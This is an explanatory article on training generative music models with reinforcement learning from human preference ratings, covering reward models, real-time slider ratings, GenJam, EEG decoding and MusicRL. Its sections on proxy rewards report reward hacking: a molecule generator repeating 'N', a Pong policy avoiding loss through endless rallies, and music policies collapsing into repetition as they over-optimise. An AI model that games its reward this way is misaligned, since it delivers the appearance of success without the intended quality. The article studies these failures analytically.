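# Human aesthetic ratings as a training target for generative music

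## What does it mean to train a music model on a stand-in for quality?

A generative music model is a computer program that produces new music, either as sound or as notation. Most such models start by imitation, learning from a large collection of existing music which notes or sounds tend to follow which. Some are then trained further by reinforcement learning. The model generates pieces, each piece receives a number called the *reward*, and training adjusts the model to produce high-reward pieces more often. The model being trained is called the *policy*.

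Ideally the reward would measure how good the music is. Nobody can compute that, so developers use a computable substitute, such as how well a melody follows a list of rules or its predicted listener rating. Training raises the score on the substitute, but it improves the music only to the extent that higher scores correspond to better music.

### Learning by prediction

The imitation stage begins by cutting music into tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. In notation a token might stand for a pitch, a loudness or the start of a bar; in audio it stands for a tiny slice of compressed sound. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training pushes up the probability of the one that actually came next. Over a whole piece of T tokens, the quantity that training raises is

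log p(a₁) + log p(a₂ | a₁) + … + log p(a_T | a₁, …, a_{T−1})

This is likelihood training, and it produces the *base model*. To compose, the model draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the piece and repeats. *SMART* (Jonason, Casini and Sturm, 2025) used likelihood training to build a small base model from 216,850 piano files in MIDI, a format that records which notes are played, when and how loudly, but not the sound itself.

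That sum doesn't measure quality. Each note of a hack's waltz counts as much as each note of a Chopin waltz, and a model does best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the collection. So likelihood training teaches a model to produce typical music. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, which describes an attempt to do better, the independent writer Gwern points out that such a model has to imitate the bad examples along with the good. The model also continues only from real pieces during training, but when it generates music it has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes.

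A model can do well on a stand-in for quality and still write dull music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs until it could predict the next event with 92% accuracy. When they let it compose, 63% of its notes were part of an excessive repetition of a single note, and fewer than 1% of its melodies began on the tonic, the home note of the key. They found the melodies "usually dull". High accuracy is probably compatible with dull music here because repeating what just happened is often a safe guess.

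An obvious fix is to label the training pieces by quality and then ask the model for a five-star one. Labels for author or genre do steer such models. Gwern doubted, without testing it, that labels would also work for quality, which is a subtler property than genre.

### Recognising without defining

People can often hear two pieces and say which they prefer, but they can't state the rule behind the choice in a form that a program could apply to any piece. Music belongs to a wider class of tasks in which a person can recognise the behaviour they want but not necessarily demonstrate it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses this class.

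In *P ?= NP* (2017), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson surveys the open question of whether, roughly, a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If it could, and by a practical method, a programmer who wanted symphonies as good as Mozart's would need only a program that can tell great music from the rest, which Aaronson calls a "seemingly easier problem". Composing would become a search through possible scores for one that the program accepts.

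Gwern quotes this passage as the case for training on preferences, but the reduction holds only if P equals NP, which most computer scientists disbelieve. Aaronson also suggests getting the recogniser by training a neural network on the artistic preferences of hundreds of experts, and immediately adds that its performance would be "an empirical question outside the scope of mathematics". Music researchers don't need P to equal NP, because they are happy with a search that finds better pieces rather than the best one, but they need a recogniser that is right about whatever the search finds, including music unlike anything a person has written or judged.

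### Rules written by hand

Researchers tried writing rules for recognising good music by hand before they tried training a model to recognise it. *Tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning* (2016), a blog post from Google's music-generation project Magenta about an early version of *Sequence Tutor*, proposes teaching the network that notes belong to keys and chords follow progressions, as any beginning student learns.

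Jaques and colleagues took their rules from a textbook on melodic composition. A melody earned reward for staying in key, starting on the tonic, resolving its leaps, having a single highest and lowest note, using harmonious intervals, and containing motifs and repeating them. It lost reward for repeating one note too often, or for closely resembling itself at a lag of one, two or three beats (high autocorrelation).

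In addition to the rules, training used a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which lowers the policy's score when its output probabilities move away from those of the base model. Say the policy gives some note a probability of 0.8 where the base model would have given it 0.1. Each time the policy plays that note, it adds log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1, to a running total. The average of these amounts over everything the policy plays is the divergence, and a constant sets how many points for following the rules offset one unit of it. Without the penalty, the policy follows the rules but loses what the base model learned from songs. When Jaques and colleagues trained a version on the rules alone, the base model gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, which is what notes picked at random from the 38 options would get.

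With the penalty in place, the best-liked kind of tuned model changed as follows.

| Measure, over 100,000 melodies | Base model | After training on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Notes inside an excessive repetition | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% |
| Notes belonging to a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% |
| Notes belonging to a repeated motif | 0.007% | 0.11% |
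| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Melodies with a single highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% |

Across 192 ratings of paired melodies, listeners preferred all three variants of the method to the base model by a clear margin, but the base model is a weak baseline because it gets stuck on one note.

In the lower rows of the table, two of the rewarded properties got worse. Jaques and colleagues attribute the failure to produce a single highest note to the size of the rewards, since the model lost 100 points for each excessively repeated note but earned only 3 for a unique highest or lowest note. After training, three quarters of the notes belonged to a motif, but almost none belonged to a motif that returned later in the piece, which is most of what makes a motif worth having.

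Some of these rules also conflict. A motif that returns after two beats satisfies the rule about repeating motifs but raises the autocorrelation that another rule punishes. The outcome depends on how the rules are weighted, and no music theory textbook supplies the weights. Jaques and colleagues kept the reward values and KL setting that sounded best to them, so human taste still shaped the system. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that rule sets "can be incomplete or contradictory", and that music theory only approximates what people like. Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, for instance, is widely admired, though it starts away from the tonic and strikes the same note three times. Jaques and colleagues themselves called their rules an incomplete measure, meant only to guide the model towards traditional structure.

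Rules remain useful for the narrower job of checking whether a tune meets specific requirements. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, rewarded a language model for meeting up to three requirements at a time out of eight that a program can check, including metre, length, pitch range and form. The share of mixed requests that it met in full rose from 16% to about 80%. Key was harder to check. A model can label a tune "D minor" without writing it in D minor, and the standard statistical analysis of a tune's notes matched the written key on only 75% of 400 traditional tunes. Liu and Tang therefore required both the right label and an analysis that gave the requested key or its close relative. Since verifying a key takes this much care, a program that verifies beauty seems a long way off. Liu and Tang also warn against reading a compliance score as a quality score.

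### Rewards learned from listeners

The alternative is to ask people. Asking them about everything is impossible, because reinforcement learning on a large network can need millions of judgements and nobody has the patience. Christiano and colleagues got round this by training a second network, the *reward model*, to predict what people would say, and then letting the policy learn from the predictions. The loop runs like this:

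1. The policy generates a batch of clips.
2. People hear or watch some of them in pairs and pick the better of each pair.
3. The reward model adjusts its scores to fit all the choices collected so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that its output scores higher, and the new output goes back to step 1.

Christiano and colleagues worked with video games and simulated robots, not music. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which nobody had a formula for, using 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. They asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. They also found that returning to step 1 matters. In the table-tennis game Pong, a reward model that saw only early play captured just part of the goal, and the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win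 any, which led to endless rallies.

Music researchers have varied the second step. Cideron and colleagues collected 300,000 pairwise choices from users of a public music generator. Other designs use numerical ratings of a clip, or a slider that the listener moves while the music plays. Instead of collecting ratings, Jonason and colleagues used an existing predictor from Meta, which estimates the score out of ten that raters would give a ten-second clip for enjoyment. In their version of step 4, the policy generated eight clips for each prompt, the predictor scored them, and training made the clips that scored above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable.

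Turning choices into scores takes a little mathematics. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which gives each piece a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 0.405 in A's favour gives 1/(1 + 0.667), or 60%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the same model in terms of hidden strengths. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 2, A wins 3 times in 5, and 0.405 is the natural logarithm of 3/2. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work on the same principle. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them.

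Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. If the model gave A a 60% chance of being picked and the listener picked A, the penalty is −log 0.6, about 0.51. If the listener picked B, the penalty is −log 0.4, about 0.92, and training changes the scores more. The reward model is a neural network that computes its score from the music itself, so once fitted it can score pieces that nobody has heard.

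The formula is more a convenience than a theory of taste. It gives each piece a single number, so a prediction that 60% will prefer A could mean that everybody leans slightly towards A, or that six listeners in ten love A and the other four can't stand it. It also can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert's textbook describes it only as a useful approximation that often works well.

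The KL penalty carries over from the rule-based systems. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) gives the standard objective, in which the policy maximises its average predicted reward minus a constant β times its divergence from the base model. The penalty still protects what the base model learned from real music. It also keeps the policy from producing sounds that the reward model has no evidence about and may score very inaccurately.

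### Proxy and target

The *target* is what we want, here the quality of the music, and a *proxy* is a measurable quantity that training optimises in its place. A learned reward depends on a chain of proxies. The reward model predicts ratings, ratings record what some listeners felt about a clip, and those feelings are some evidence about the piece. Each step can lose information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states the assumption behind this approach, that the behaviour scoring best on the learned reward is also best by the true reward. This is a much stronger assumption than that the two rewards usually agree.

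*Reward misspecification* occurs when a reward does not fully express what its designers want. Jonason and colleagues found an example while setting up their system. When they played the same ten pieces through several sets of recorded instrument samples, the average predicted enjoyment ranged from 5.35 with one set to 6.60 with another. A good part of that reward therefore depends on the sound of the piano, which is a problem for someone who wants better compositions.

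*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy exploits flaws in its reward to score higher without delivering what the reward was meant to measure. Jaques and colleagues encountered it when they applied their melody method to chemistry, with a reward for valid, drug-like molecules. The model learned to score well by writing the one-letter molecule "N" over and over, or an endless chain of carbon atoms. They added penalties for both, but the model still drifted towards simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and its average on one of the rewarded measures, an index of drug-likeness, fell from 0.68 to 0.42.

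The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Once people make a measure into a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. Jonason and colleagues describe *over-optimisation* as a known version of this in reinforcement learning, where pushing a proxy reward past some critical point makes the true objective worse. Before that point, the proxy and the music can improve together. Because the reward keeps rising on both sides of the point, you can't tell from the reward alone when training has passed it.

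## How would training on listeners' real-time pleasure and interest work?

A *real-time rating* is a judgement that a listener makes while the music plays, usually by moving a slider. Psychologists have collected such ratings for decades and call the method continuous response. Training on these ratings could teach the policy which bars people enjoyed, whereas a single rating given after the clip ends doesn't separate a good chorus from the weak verse before it.

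There is no standard recipe for this, but the parts exist. A designer who wanted to train on pleasure and interest, which aren't the same thing, could combine them like this:

1. Listeners hear a piece and move two sliders, one for pleasure and one for interest. A computer records both positions twice a second.
2. The designer shifts every trace earlier, to allow for the time people take to react.
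3. The designer rescales each listener's readings, so that people who make large movements don't count for more than people who make small ones.
4. Averaging across listeners leaves two curves per piece.
5. A reward model learns to predict the two curves from the music alone.
6. The policy generates new pieces, the reward model predicts their curves, and training raises a weighted sum of the predictions, minus the usual KL penalty.

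### From sliders to curves

At two readings per second, each slider gives 360 readings per listener over a three-minute piece. Thirty listeners with two sliders each produce 21,600 readings. These contain much less information than 21,600 independent ratings would, because a slider at rest repeats its last value. Twenty identical readings in a row may mean that the listener's response stayed the same, or that their mind wandered.

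At 120 beats a minute, a 4/4 bar lasts two seconds, so a listener who reacts two seconds late is one bar, or four readings, behind. Without the shift in step 2, the reward for the chorus's entry goes to the following bar. Studies of continuous response commonly find lags of roughly one to three seconds, and shorter ones after a sudden loud change. Lags also differ between people. If half the listeners respond to a brief thrill after one second and the other half after three, their average has two peaks, each half as high as one listener's, and no single shift can merge them.

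Listeners typically need several seconds of music, often around eight, to settle on a first judgement. Until then, the reading mostly reflects where the slider started, so researchers tend to discard the opening of the trace. Eight seconds is only 16 of 360 readings, but at 120 beats a minute it covers the first four bars of the piece, and the policy then gets no direct reward for them. Real-time ratings also need pieces longer than the ten-second clips that Meta's enjoyment predictor scores, because the discarded opening would take up most of such a clip.

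Rescaling usually means subtracting the listener's average from each reading and dividing by the listener's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the readings spread. If two listeners both average 50, but one has a standard deviation of 5 and the other 20, a reading of 60 becomes +2 for the first and +0.5 for the second. The average and standard deviation have to come from everything the listener rated. If the designer rescales each piece separately, every trace averages zero, and every piece gets the same total however much the listener liked it.

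Fitting the reward model to these ratings is more direct than fitting it to pairwise choices. The model predicts pleasure and interest for every half-second, and training reduces the squared difference between its predictions and the listeners' average ratings. The model should receive only the music up to that moment, because that is all the listeners had heard when they gave their ratings.

### Weights, lag and sum

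The reward for moment t in the music is

r(t) = a·pleasure(t + lag) + b·interest(t + lag)

and training raises the total of r(t) over the piece. This is a short formula with a lot of musical taste in it.

The weights a and b set how much pleasure counts relative to interest. Suppose a lullaby gets +1 for pleasure and −0.5 for interest, and a difficult fugue gets the reverse. With both weights at 1, each piece gets a reward of 0.5 per reading. Raising a to 2 gives the lullaby 1.5 and the fugue 0, and raising b to 2 instead swaps those rewards. A designer could avoid choosing the weights by fitting them to a later judgment of the whole piece, but that judgment would then be the real target and the slider readings only a way to predict it. Doubling both weights has the same effect as halving β, the constant on the KL penalty, so the policy moves further from the base model to get higher ratings.

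A designer who uses a single lag assumes that pleasure and interest take equally long to register, at every tempo and for every kind of event. Giving each slider its own lag avoids that assumption but requires measuring both lags.

Summing the readings ignores their order. A piece that stays at 0.5 for all 360 readings totals 180, and so does one that spends two and a half minutes at 0.3 and thirty seconds at 1.5, wherever those thirty seconds fall. Anyone who considers these different musical experiences already disagrees with the formula, whether or not momentary ratings predict what people say afterwards. The sum also depends on length. A piece can score more by continuing while its readings average above zero, but if they average below zero, the policy does best to stop early. Dividing by length fixes this, but then one brilliant minute scores higher than the same minute followed by two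 good ones.

### Credit for a climax

Correcting for lag accounts for listeners' delay in moving the slider, but it doesn't solve credit assignment, the reinforcement learning problem of working out which earlier choices earned a later reward. Listeners push the slider up when the climax arrives, though the climax may work only because of the thirty seconds that prepared it. Shifting the ratings by a longer interval can't solve this, because the build-up lasts two bars in one piece and two minutes in another.

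The standard approach credits each choice with all the rewards that come after it, shrinking them with distance:

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

Here each step is one reading, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a bar thirty seconds, or 60 readings, before the climax gets 0.9⁶⁰ of the credit, about 0.2%, so training gives the policy almost no reward for preparing the climax that far ahead. At 0.99 the bar gets 55%. At 1 it gets full credit, but so does every other earlier bar, including any with a clumsy modulation. Only comparison across many generated pieces can show which bars helped, because passages that tend to precede good climaxes gain credit on average, while passages that were there by chance don't. The large number of pieces required is another reason to have a reward model do the rating.

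If the reward model receives too little music at a time, the policy may not learn to prepare a climax, whatever the value of γ. Suppose the reward model receives only the last ten seconds. Its prediction for the climax then doesn't depend on what happened thirty seconds earlier, so the policy can get the full reward for a climax with no preparation, even though human listeners would have rated it lower. The reward model therefore needs to receive at least as much music as the longest preparation that the designer wants the policy to learn.

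Even with perfect credit assignment, training may favor mild pleasantness over a tense build-up and climax. At two ratings per second, if listeners find twenty tense seconds slightly unpleasant (−0.5) and the ten-second climax thrilling (+2), the passage totals −20 + 40 = 20. Thirty seconds of mild pleasantness at 0.5 totals 30. This is probably the best argument for the interest slider, since people can be uncomfortable and gripped at once. If interest runs at +1 during the build-up, weighting it equally with pleasure raises the build-up's total from −20 to +20.

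### GenJam

Listeners trained a music program in real time long before anyone trained a modern reward model on music. John Biles, a jazz trumpeter at the Rochester Institute of Technology, introduced the program, GenJam, in 1994. It improvises solos using a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, breeds new ones from the fitter members and discards the weaker ones.

GenJam has two populations, one of 64 single bars and one of 48 phrases. Each bar has eight slots, and each slot holds a rest, a continuation of the previous note, or one of 14 notes from a scale that fits the current chord. Each phrase is a list of four bars, and a solo is a random string of phrases over a computerised rhythm section. Because the scale always fits the chord, GenJam can't play a theoretically wrong note, which keeps it competent but also stops it from breaking rules the way great improvisers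 do.

A person called the mentor listens to the solo and types "g" for good, "b" for bad, or nothing. Each "g" adds one to the fitness of both the bar and the phrase that are playing, and each "b" subtracts one. Biles notes in *Life with GenJam* that the two keys are convenient for the left hand, which leaves the right hand free.

After the solo, the program draws four members of a population at random and uses the two fittest as parents. It cuts their codes at a random point and swaps the ends to make two children, then alters one child by a musical operation such as transposing it or playing it backwards. The children replace the other two members. The program repeats this until half of each population is new, and then the next solo begins.

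Biles measured the lag between the music and mentors' reactions so that he could correct for it. He hid quotations from well-known tunes among random bars, asked mentors to type "g" when they recognised something, and tried different delays at different tempos to see which put the most keystrokes in the right bar. Delays counted in beats worked better than delays counted in seconds, because mentors reacted faster to faster tunes. He settled on a delay of two beats for bars, so a keystroke on beat three or four counts towards the current bar, and one on beat one or two counts towards the previous bar. Two beats last one second at 120 beats a minute and half a second at 240.

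This suggests that designers using sliders could set the lag in beats, at least for music with a steady pulse. Two beats may not be the right lag, because recognising a tune is easier than deciding whether you like it. Opinions about phrases clearly took longer to form than opinions about bars, and Biles gave phrases a delay of a full bar.

He also tried to collect two ratings at once, with capital letters for the phrase and lowercase letters for the bar. He dropped the idea because mentors couldn't decide quickly enough which of the two they were judging, let alone press the right key. This suggests that listeners would struggle to use separate sliders for pleasure and interest at the same time. They could instead hear the piece twice and rate one quality each time, but nothing would be new on the second hearing, which would presumably affect the interest ratings most.

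Volunteers at Biles's booth at an annual technology fair also used the keys in very different ways. Some tapped on every beat and switched keys when their opinion changed. Others tapped once a bar, once every several bars, or rapidly and out of time. GenJam could handle this variation without rescaling because its selection step depends only on how four candidates rank in fitness, not on the size of the differences between them. A summed reward depends on the size of those differences, so the slider ratings need the rescaling in step 3.

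Nearly everyone found it hard to rate music in real time. People don't usually give music their full attention, and even professional music teachers struggled to give opinions during a performance instead of after it. Volunteers with no background in jazz, music or computing rarely continued past one tune. A data set of real-time ratings will therefore tend to over-represent people who are comfortable giving them.

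Biles found that he could concentrate for about 24 phrases per solo, or three times through a 32-bar tune, so he set the phrase population at 48 to let each generation's 24 new phrases fit in one solo. At 120 beats a minute, 24 phrases take a little over three minutes to hear, and a million would take more than 2,200 hours. Biles calls this the fitness bottleneck. It is more severe for music than for pictures because a person can look over a whole page of pictures at once.

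### Replacing the mentor

One way to ease the feedback bottleneck is to add listeners. In *GenJam Populi*, Biles and Eign describe giving each audience member a card that was green on one side and red on the other. Biles watched from the stage and typed "g" or "b" according to which colour he saw more of. At a concert in Hartford, Connecticut, in November 1994, the audience trained a small version of GenJam over three solos, and Biles then played a tune with the result. They later built boxes with buttons to collect the votes automatically. They hoped that feedback from several listeners at once would be faster and more reliable. The gain in reliability is more plausible, because a bigger audience casts more votes per phrase but, since everyone hears the same solo, doesn't get through more phrases an hour.

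Another way is to train a network to judge the music in the mentor's place, which is the idea behind today's reward models. Biles, Anderson and Loggi (1996) tried this in *Neural network fitness functions for a musical IGA* (an IGA is an interactive genetic algorithm, in which a person is the judge), using data from populations that mentors had already trained. They used cascade correlation, a technique that adds units to a network as it learns, but the attempt failed.

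In *Evolutionary Music*, a 2004 tutorial, Biles says that networks seldom work as judges of music because they seldom generalise beyond their examples, the features they receive don't capture the essence of the music, and they ignore its context. Context matters in GenJam because 48 phrases of four bars each draw on only 64 bars, so the average bar appears in three phrases, over whatever chords the tune supplies. One of Biles's example phrases has a fitness of 25 but contains a bar with a fitness of −9. That bar evidently did better in some places than in others, so a network that receives only the bar has no single right answer to learn. A trained soloist also provides very little data by present standards, with scores for only 64 bars and 48 phrases.

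Other attempts from those years had similar results. Johanson's *GP Music System Page* presents a 1997 program that evolved short melodies, judged by either a person or a network trained on a person's ratings. According to Biles, raters could score melodies from 1 to 100 or compare them in pairs, and the networks trained on the scores "worked less badly". The task was hard even though each melody was a single line of equal-length notes. In 1995 Spector and Alpern trained a network on existing musical works instead of ratings and used it as the critic, but the music it scored highest didn't appeal to them artistically. Tokui and Iba's rhythm program CONGA (2000) used a network only to thin out the candidates before a person chose among them.

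A modern reward model might succeed where these attempts failed, because it can learn from hundreds of thousands of judgements and can receive the surrounding music, which addresses Biles's complaint about context. It would still have no record of what the listener heard earlier that evening, and familiarity affects how people respond to music. Biles regularly retrained or replaced his own soloists when they became too predictable.

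Biles took a third approach and removed the ratings. His doubts began when a musically capable volunteer liked GenJam's playing but wasn't convinced that his own keystrokes had shaped it. Biles had already tried training soloists without feedback in 1994, and they sounded little better after dozens of generations than at the start. When he repeated the test about five years later, with improved starting material and better musical operations, the untrained soloists sounded good but still seldom produced the "really nice moments" of a well-trained soloist. Mentors who deliberately trained GenJam to sound bad succeeded easily, so the feedback did steer the program. Biles made all these judgments by ear himself, without blind listening.

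The deciding factor was trading fours, the jazz custom in which soloists alternate every four bars. GenJam alters what the trumpeter has just played and immediately plays the result as its answer. As Biles explains in *GenJam in Transition* (2002), there is no chance to reject a bad answer when improvising, so the program uses no fitness here and relies on operations that turn one good phrase into another. He found these exchanges more compelling than the full solos that mentors had trained, so he started the full solos from good phrases as well. The later GenJam picks 16 four-bar licks (stock melodic ideas) from a database based on a published book of licks, and recombines them to make another 32. Biles concluded that if the generators are good, their output doesn't need to be tested.

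In modern terms, Biles dropped the reward and improved the base model. That made sense for a trumpeter who needed a system that played reliably on stage. It doesn't show how much ratings could add to a strong base model, though his second no-feedback test suggests that ratings added the best moments.

### Ratings without a slider

Some designers have tried to get real-time ratings without asking for them. Biles's tutorial describes the Sound Gallery, an installation with loudspeakers in the corners of a room, which counted visitors standing near a loudspeaker as votes for its sound. However, people also move towards a loudspeaker to find out what the noise is, not only because they like it. The tutorial also describes an automatic disc jockey from Hewlett-Packard that chose records by how animated the crowd was.

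*A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists* (Kondoh, Etani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used brain signals to try to give listeners chills, the goosebumps or shivers that can come with intense musical pleasure. The system only chose existing songs, so it tests the rating signal but not the training of a model that composes music.

Kondoh and colleagues played each of 24 people 90 seconds of three songs that had given them chills before and of three songs that another participant had picked. The listeners pressed a key at every chill and rated their pleasure after each song, while an earpiece recorded an electroencephalogram (EEG), a trace of the brain's electrical activity. The researchers fitted two models for each person. One predicted pleasure from the sound of a song. The other used the EEG to classify whether the person was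 hearing their own songs, which counted as high pleasure, or somebody else's. It was right on 73.6% of the data held back for testing.

The first model ranked 7,225 songs from the Japanese charts, and each participant heard four playlists of seven songs. Two playlists used songs from the top of the ranking, and two used songs from the bottom. In one playlist of each pair, the first model was retrained as the person listened, using the pleasure that the second model estimated from the EEG. This changed the ranking and therefore which songs came next. These are the averages for the 20 people in the final comparison, with chills counted over the last six songs.

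| Playlist | Chills | Pleasure (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise pleasure, with EEG updates | 10.5 | 69.5 |
| Raise pleasure, no updates | 9.5 | 60.1 |
| Lower pleasure, no updates | 6.3 | 51.1 |
| Lower pleasure, with EEG updates | 4.9 | 49.2 |

The top playlist produced significantly more chills than the bottom one, and significantly more pleasure than either of the playlists meant to lower it. Those comparisons don't isolate the effect of the brain signal, because they are between songs picked to please and songs picked not to. The first two rows do isolate it, and neither difference between them was significant (p = 0.24 for chills and 0.44 for pleasure). The 9.4-point gap in pleasure has a 95% confidence interval from −3.6 to 22.5, so the updates may have helped a good deal or not at all. Kondoh and colleagues argue that the updates helped, because the updated playlist beat the pleasure-lowering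 ones on more measures than the playlist without updates did, but this is weak evidence given that the direct comparison was inconclusive.

They also point out that, among the 17 people in that analysis, the second model decoded reliably more pleasure from the EEG with updates than without. But the updates chose songs to raise that same value, and the listeners' own ratings didn't clearly rise with it.

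The decoder may also partly measure familiarity rather than pleasure. It learned to distinguish songs that people had brought from home from songs that a stranger had picked, and people already knew the songs from home. Detecting familiarity would do limited harm in a playlist of chart hits, but more harm as a reward for a generative model, because the policy would get a higher reward for writing music that the listener feels they have heard before.

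## Does training on listeners' preferences make generated music better?

Training on listeners' preferences can make generated music better, at least for short clips. In MusicRL, an experiment with 300,000 choices by users, new listeners clearly preferred the trained model to its base model. An earlier attempt by one person failed. For several systems released in 2026, the evidence that preference training helped comes from automatic scorers, because nobody has published a test in which listeners compared the models before and after that training.

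### One rater and 7,400 ratings

*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes Gwern's failed attempt, between November 2019 and January 2020, to improve a small language model that wrote folk tunes in ABC notation, which represents notes as letters. For each comparison, Gwern played about ten seconds of each of two tunes and picked the better one. Gwern then trained a reward model on these choices, and repeated the full cycle of rating and training about 23 times.

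The total of 7,429 ratings is an overcount because each tie counted as one win for each tune. Rating took more than 40 hours. Gwern could complete about 200 ratings in a one-hour session, but only by doing nothing else, since any distraction made it impossible to remember the first tune while the second played.

For the final test, Gwern compared 210 pairs of tunes blind, with 20 seconds per tune. The tuned model won 93, or 44%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 51%, so a worthwhile improvement is unlikely, even to the taste of Gwern, the only person whose ratings had trained the model. The two sets of tunes used slightly different sampling settings, so the test doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the training.

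Long before the test, the policy kept collapsing into one note or a short figure repeated to the end of the tune, and the reward model failed to score these tunes lower. Gwern had expected repetition to be easy to deal with, but ended up writing a blacklist of more than a hundred repetitive patterns by hand. With a stronger KL penalty, the policy still collapsed, but suddenly, after a long stable stretch.

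Gwern thought the most likely cause was too few ratings, because OpenAI's researchers, whose code the project used, had needed up to 60,000 for some text tasks. The choice of pairs may have made the shortage worse, because a preference between two unrelated tunes gives little information about which of their many differences mattered. Gwern compares using two continuations of the same opening, which differ in far fewer ways, to running an experiment on identical twins.

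The automatic ratings may also have done harm by training the reward model mostly to spot faulty notation. A script marked a tune as the loser if it wouldn't play or matched the blacklist, and about 18,000 of the final 25,508 ratings came from this script. OpenAI's code also gave a fixed score of −1 to any output without a full stop near the beginning. This made sense for English sentences, but ABC tunes rarely contain full stops, so every tune scored −1 until Gwern found the rule and removed it.

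### 300,000 choices

Cideron and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had forty times as many human choices, drawn from a large public. Their base model was MusicLM, which turns a written description into audio. On a public website, users typed a prompt, received two 20-second clips and could award one a trophy. The site didn't tell people what to listen for, because the team wanted their overall taste. The team kept a choice only if the user had listened to both clips.

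They trained three versions of the model.

| Version | What training rewarded | Training steps | Wins over the base model, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicRL-R | Match to the prompt and audio quality | 10,000 | 83% |
| MusicRL-U | Predicted user choices | 2,000 | 74% |
| MusicRL-RU | Prompt match and audio quality, then predicted user choices | 10,000 + 1,000 | 87% |

The judges were new listeners with more than six years' experience listening to varied styles. Three judges rated each pair of clips, and there were 101 prompts, so each comparison of two models had 303 ratings. MusicRL-R beat the base model in 65% of the ratings, tied in 22.1% and lost in 12.9%. Dropping the ties gives the 83% in the table. Counting each tie as half a win would give 76%.

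MusicRL-R never trained on user preferences, so the 83% is not evidence for doing so. Half of its reward came from MuLan, a model that scores how well audio fits a text, and half from a network that predicts raters' scores for sound quality. The team told those raters to ignore musicality. The judges in the final test were asked to consider prompt match, audio quality and overall appeal, and MusicRL-R had trained on the first two.

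Better evidence comes from MusicRL-U's 74% win rate and from the comparison between MusicRL-RU and MusicRL-R, which MusicRL-RU won 66% of the time. Both of those models had already trained on sound quality and prompt match, and a thousand further steps on user choices still produced a clear improvement in MusicRL-RU. The gains were also substantial on a five-point scale, where judges who had no part in producing the training data gave the base model an average of 3.07, MusicRL-R and MusicRL-U 3.54 each, and MusicRL-RU 3.82.

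### How a weak predictor can help

The reward model behind these results was not very accurate. It picked the user's favourite in 60% of 15,000 held-out pairs, where guessing would get 50%. It beat chance only because it started from MusicLM's own weights. In early tests, a reward model trained from scratch did no better than guessing.

The team then tried to guess the users' choices on 156 pairs and was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 73–77% agreement for a well-known OpenAI data set of text summaries. With only 156 pairs, the true figure for music could be about 52% to 68%. The reward model could also do better than the team, because a network trained on 285,000 user choices could learn the users' average taste, which a few Google researchers may only partly share.

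A predictor with 60% accuracy can produce a music model that wins 74% of the time. Two clips that one model makes for the same prompt often differ little in appeal, so even a perfect judge of average taste would get many individual choices wrong. Training can still work if the predictor's errors mostly cancel over thousands of clips. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.405 and a 74% preference to a gap of 1.05, so the music model had to improve its average clip by only about two and a half times the gap in a 60–40 pair.

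The reward model predicted a much larger gain. During training, the average score of the policy's clips rose from −1.5 to more than 1.5, and a gap of 3 implies that 95% of listeners would prefer the new clips. Some of the shortfall may have arisen because the judges were different people from the users, and because the version they heard came from step 2,000 of a 5,000-step run, when the score may still have been lower. Even so, anyone relying on the reward model's scores would probably have overestimated the improvement.

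### What the users were choosing

Cideron and colleagues took information away from the reward model and measured how much accuracy it lost, to find out what drove users' choices. Removing the prompt made almost no difference to accuracy. Users preferred the clip with the better MuLan score in only 51.6% of pairs, and the clip with the better predicted audio quality in 53.3%.

This doesn't show that users ignore their own prompts, because both clips in a pair came from the same model and prompt and so probably matched the prompt about equally well. Someone who asks for a tango and gets one tango and one polka may well choose the tango for that reason, but the website would seldom have presented such a pair.

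When the reward model received only three to five seconds of each clip, its accuracy fell from 60% to 56%. Cideron and colleagues reason that a few seconds are enough to judge sound quality, so the drop must come from something that takes longer to hear. They conclude that musicality matters to users.

That is a fair inference, but the reward model needed only a few seconds of audio to gain six of the ten percentage points by which it beat chance (50%) on 20-second clips. What it picked up in those seconds could include the choice of instruments, the tempo or the presence of a singer. "Musicality" in this analysis also means whatever is left after accounting for prompt match and sound quality, so it could include a simple preference for one genre over another.

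### Knowing when to stop

According to the team, training began to over-optimise the user-preference reward in fewer than 2,000 steps, while the rewards for prompt match and audio quality took around 10,000 steps to optimise. Moderate training on user preferences lowered the MuLan score only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55, but further training could reduce it drastically. Similarly, after 10,000 steps of training on the audio-quality reward alone, the clips' scores from the user-preference model began to fall.

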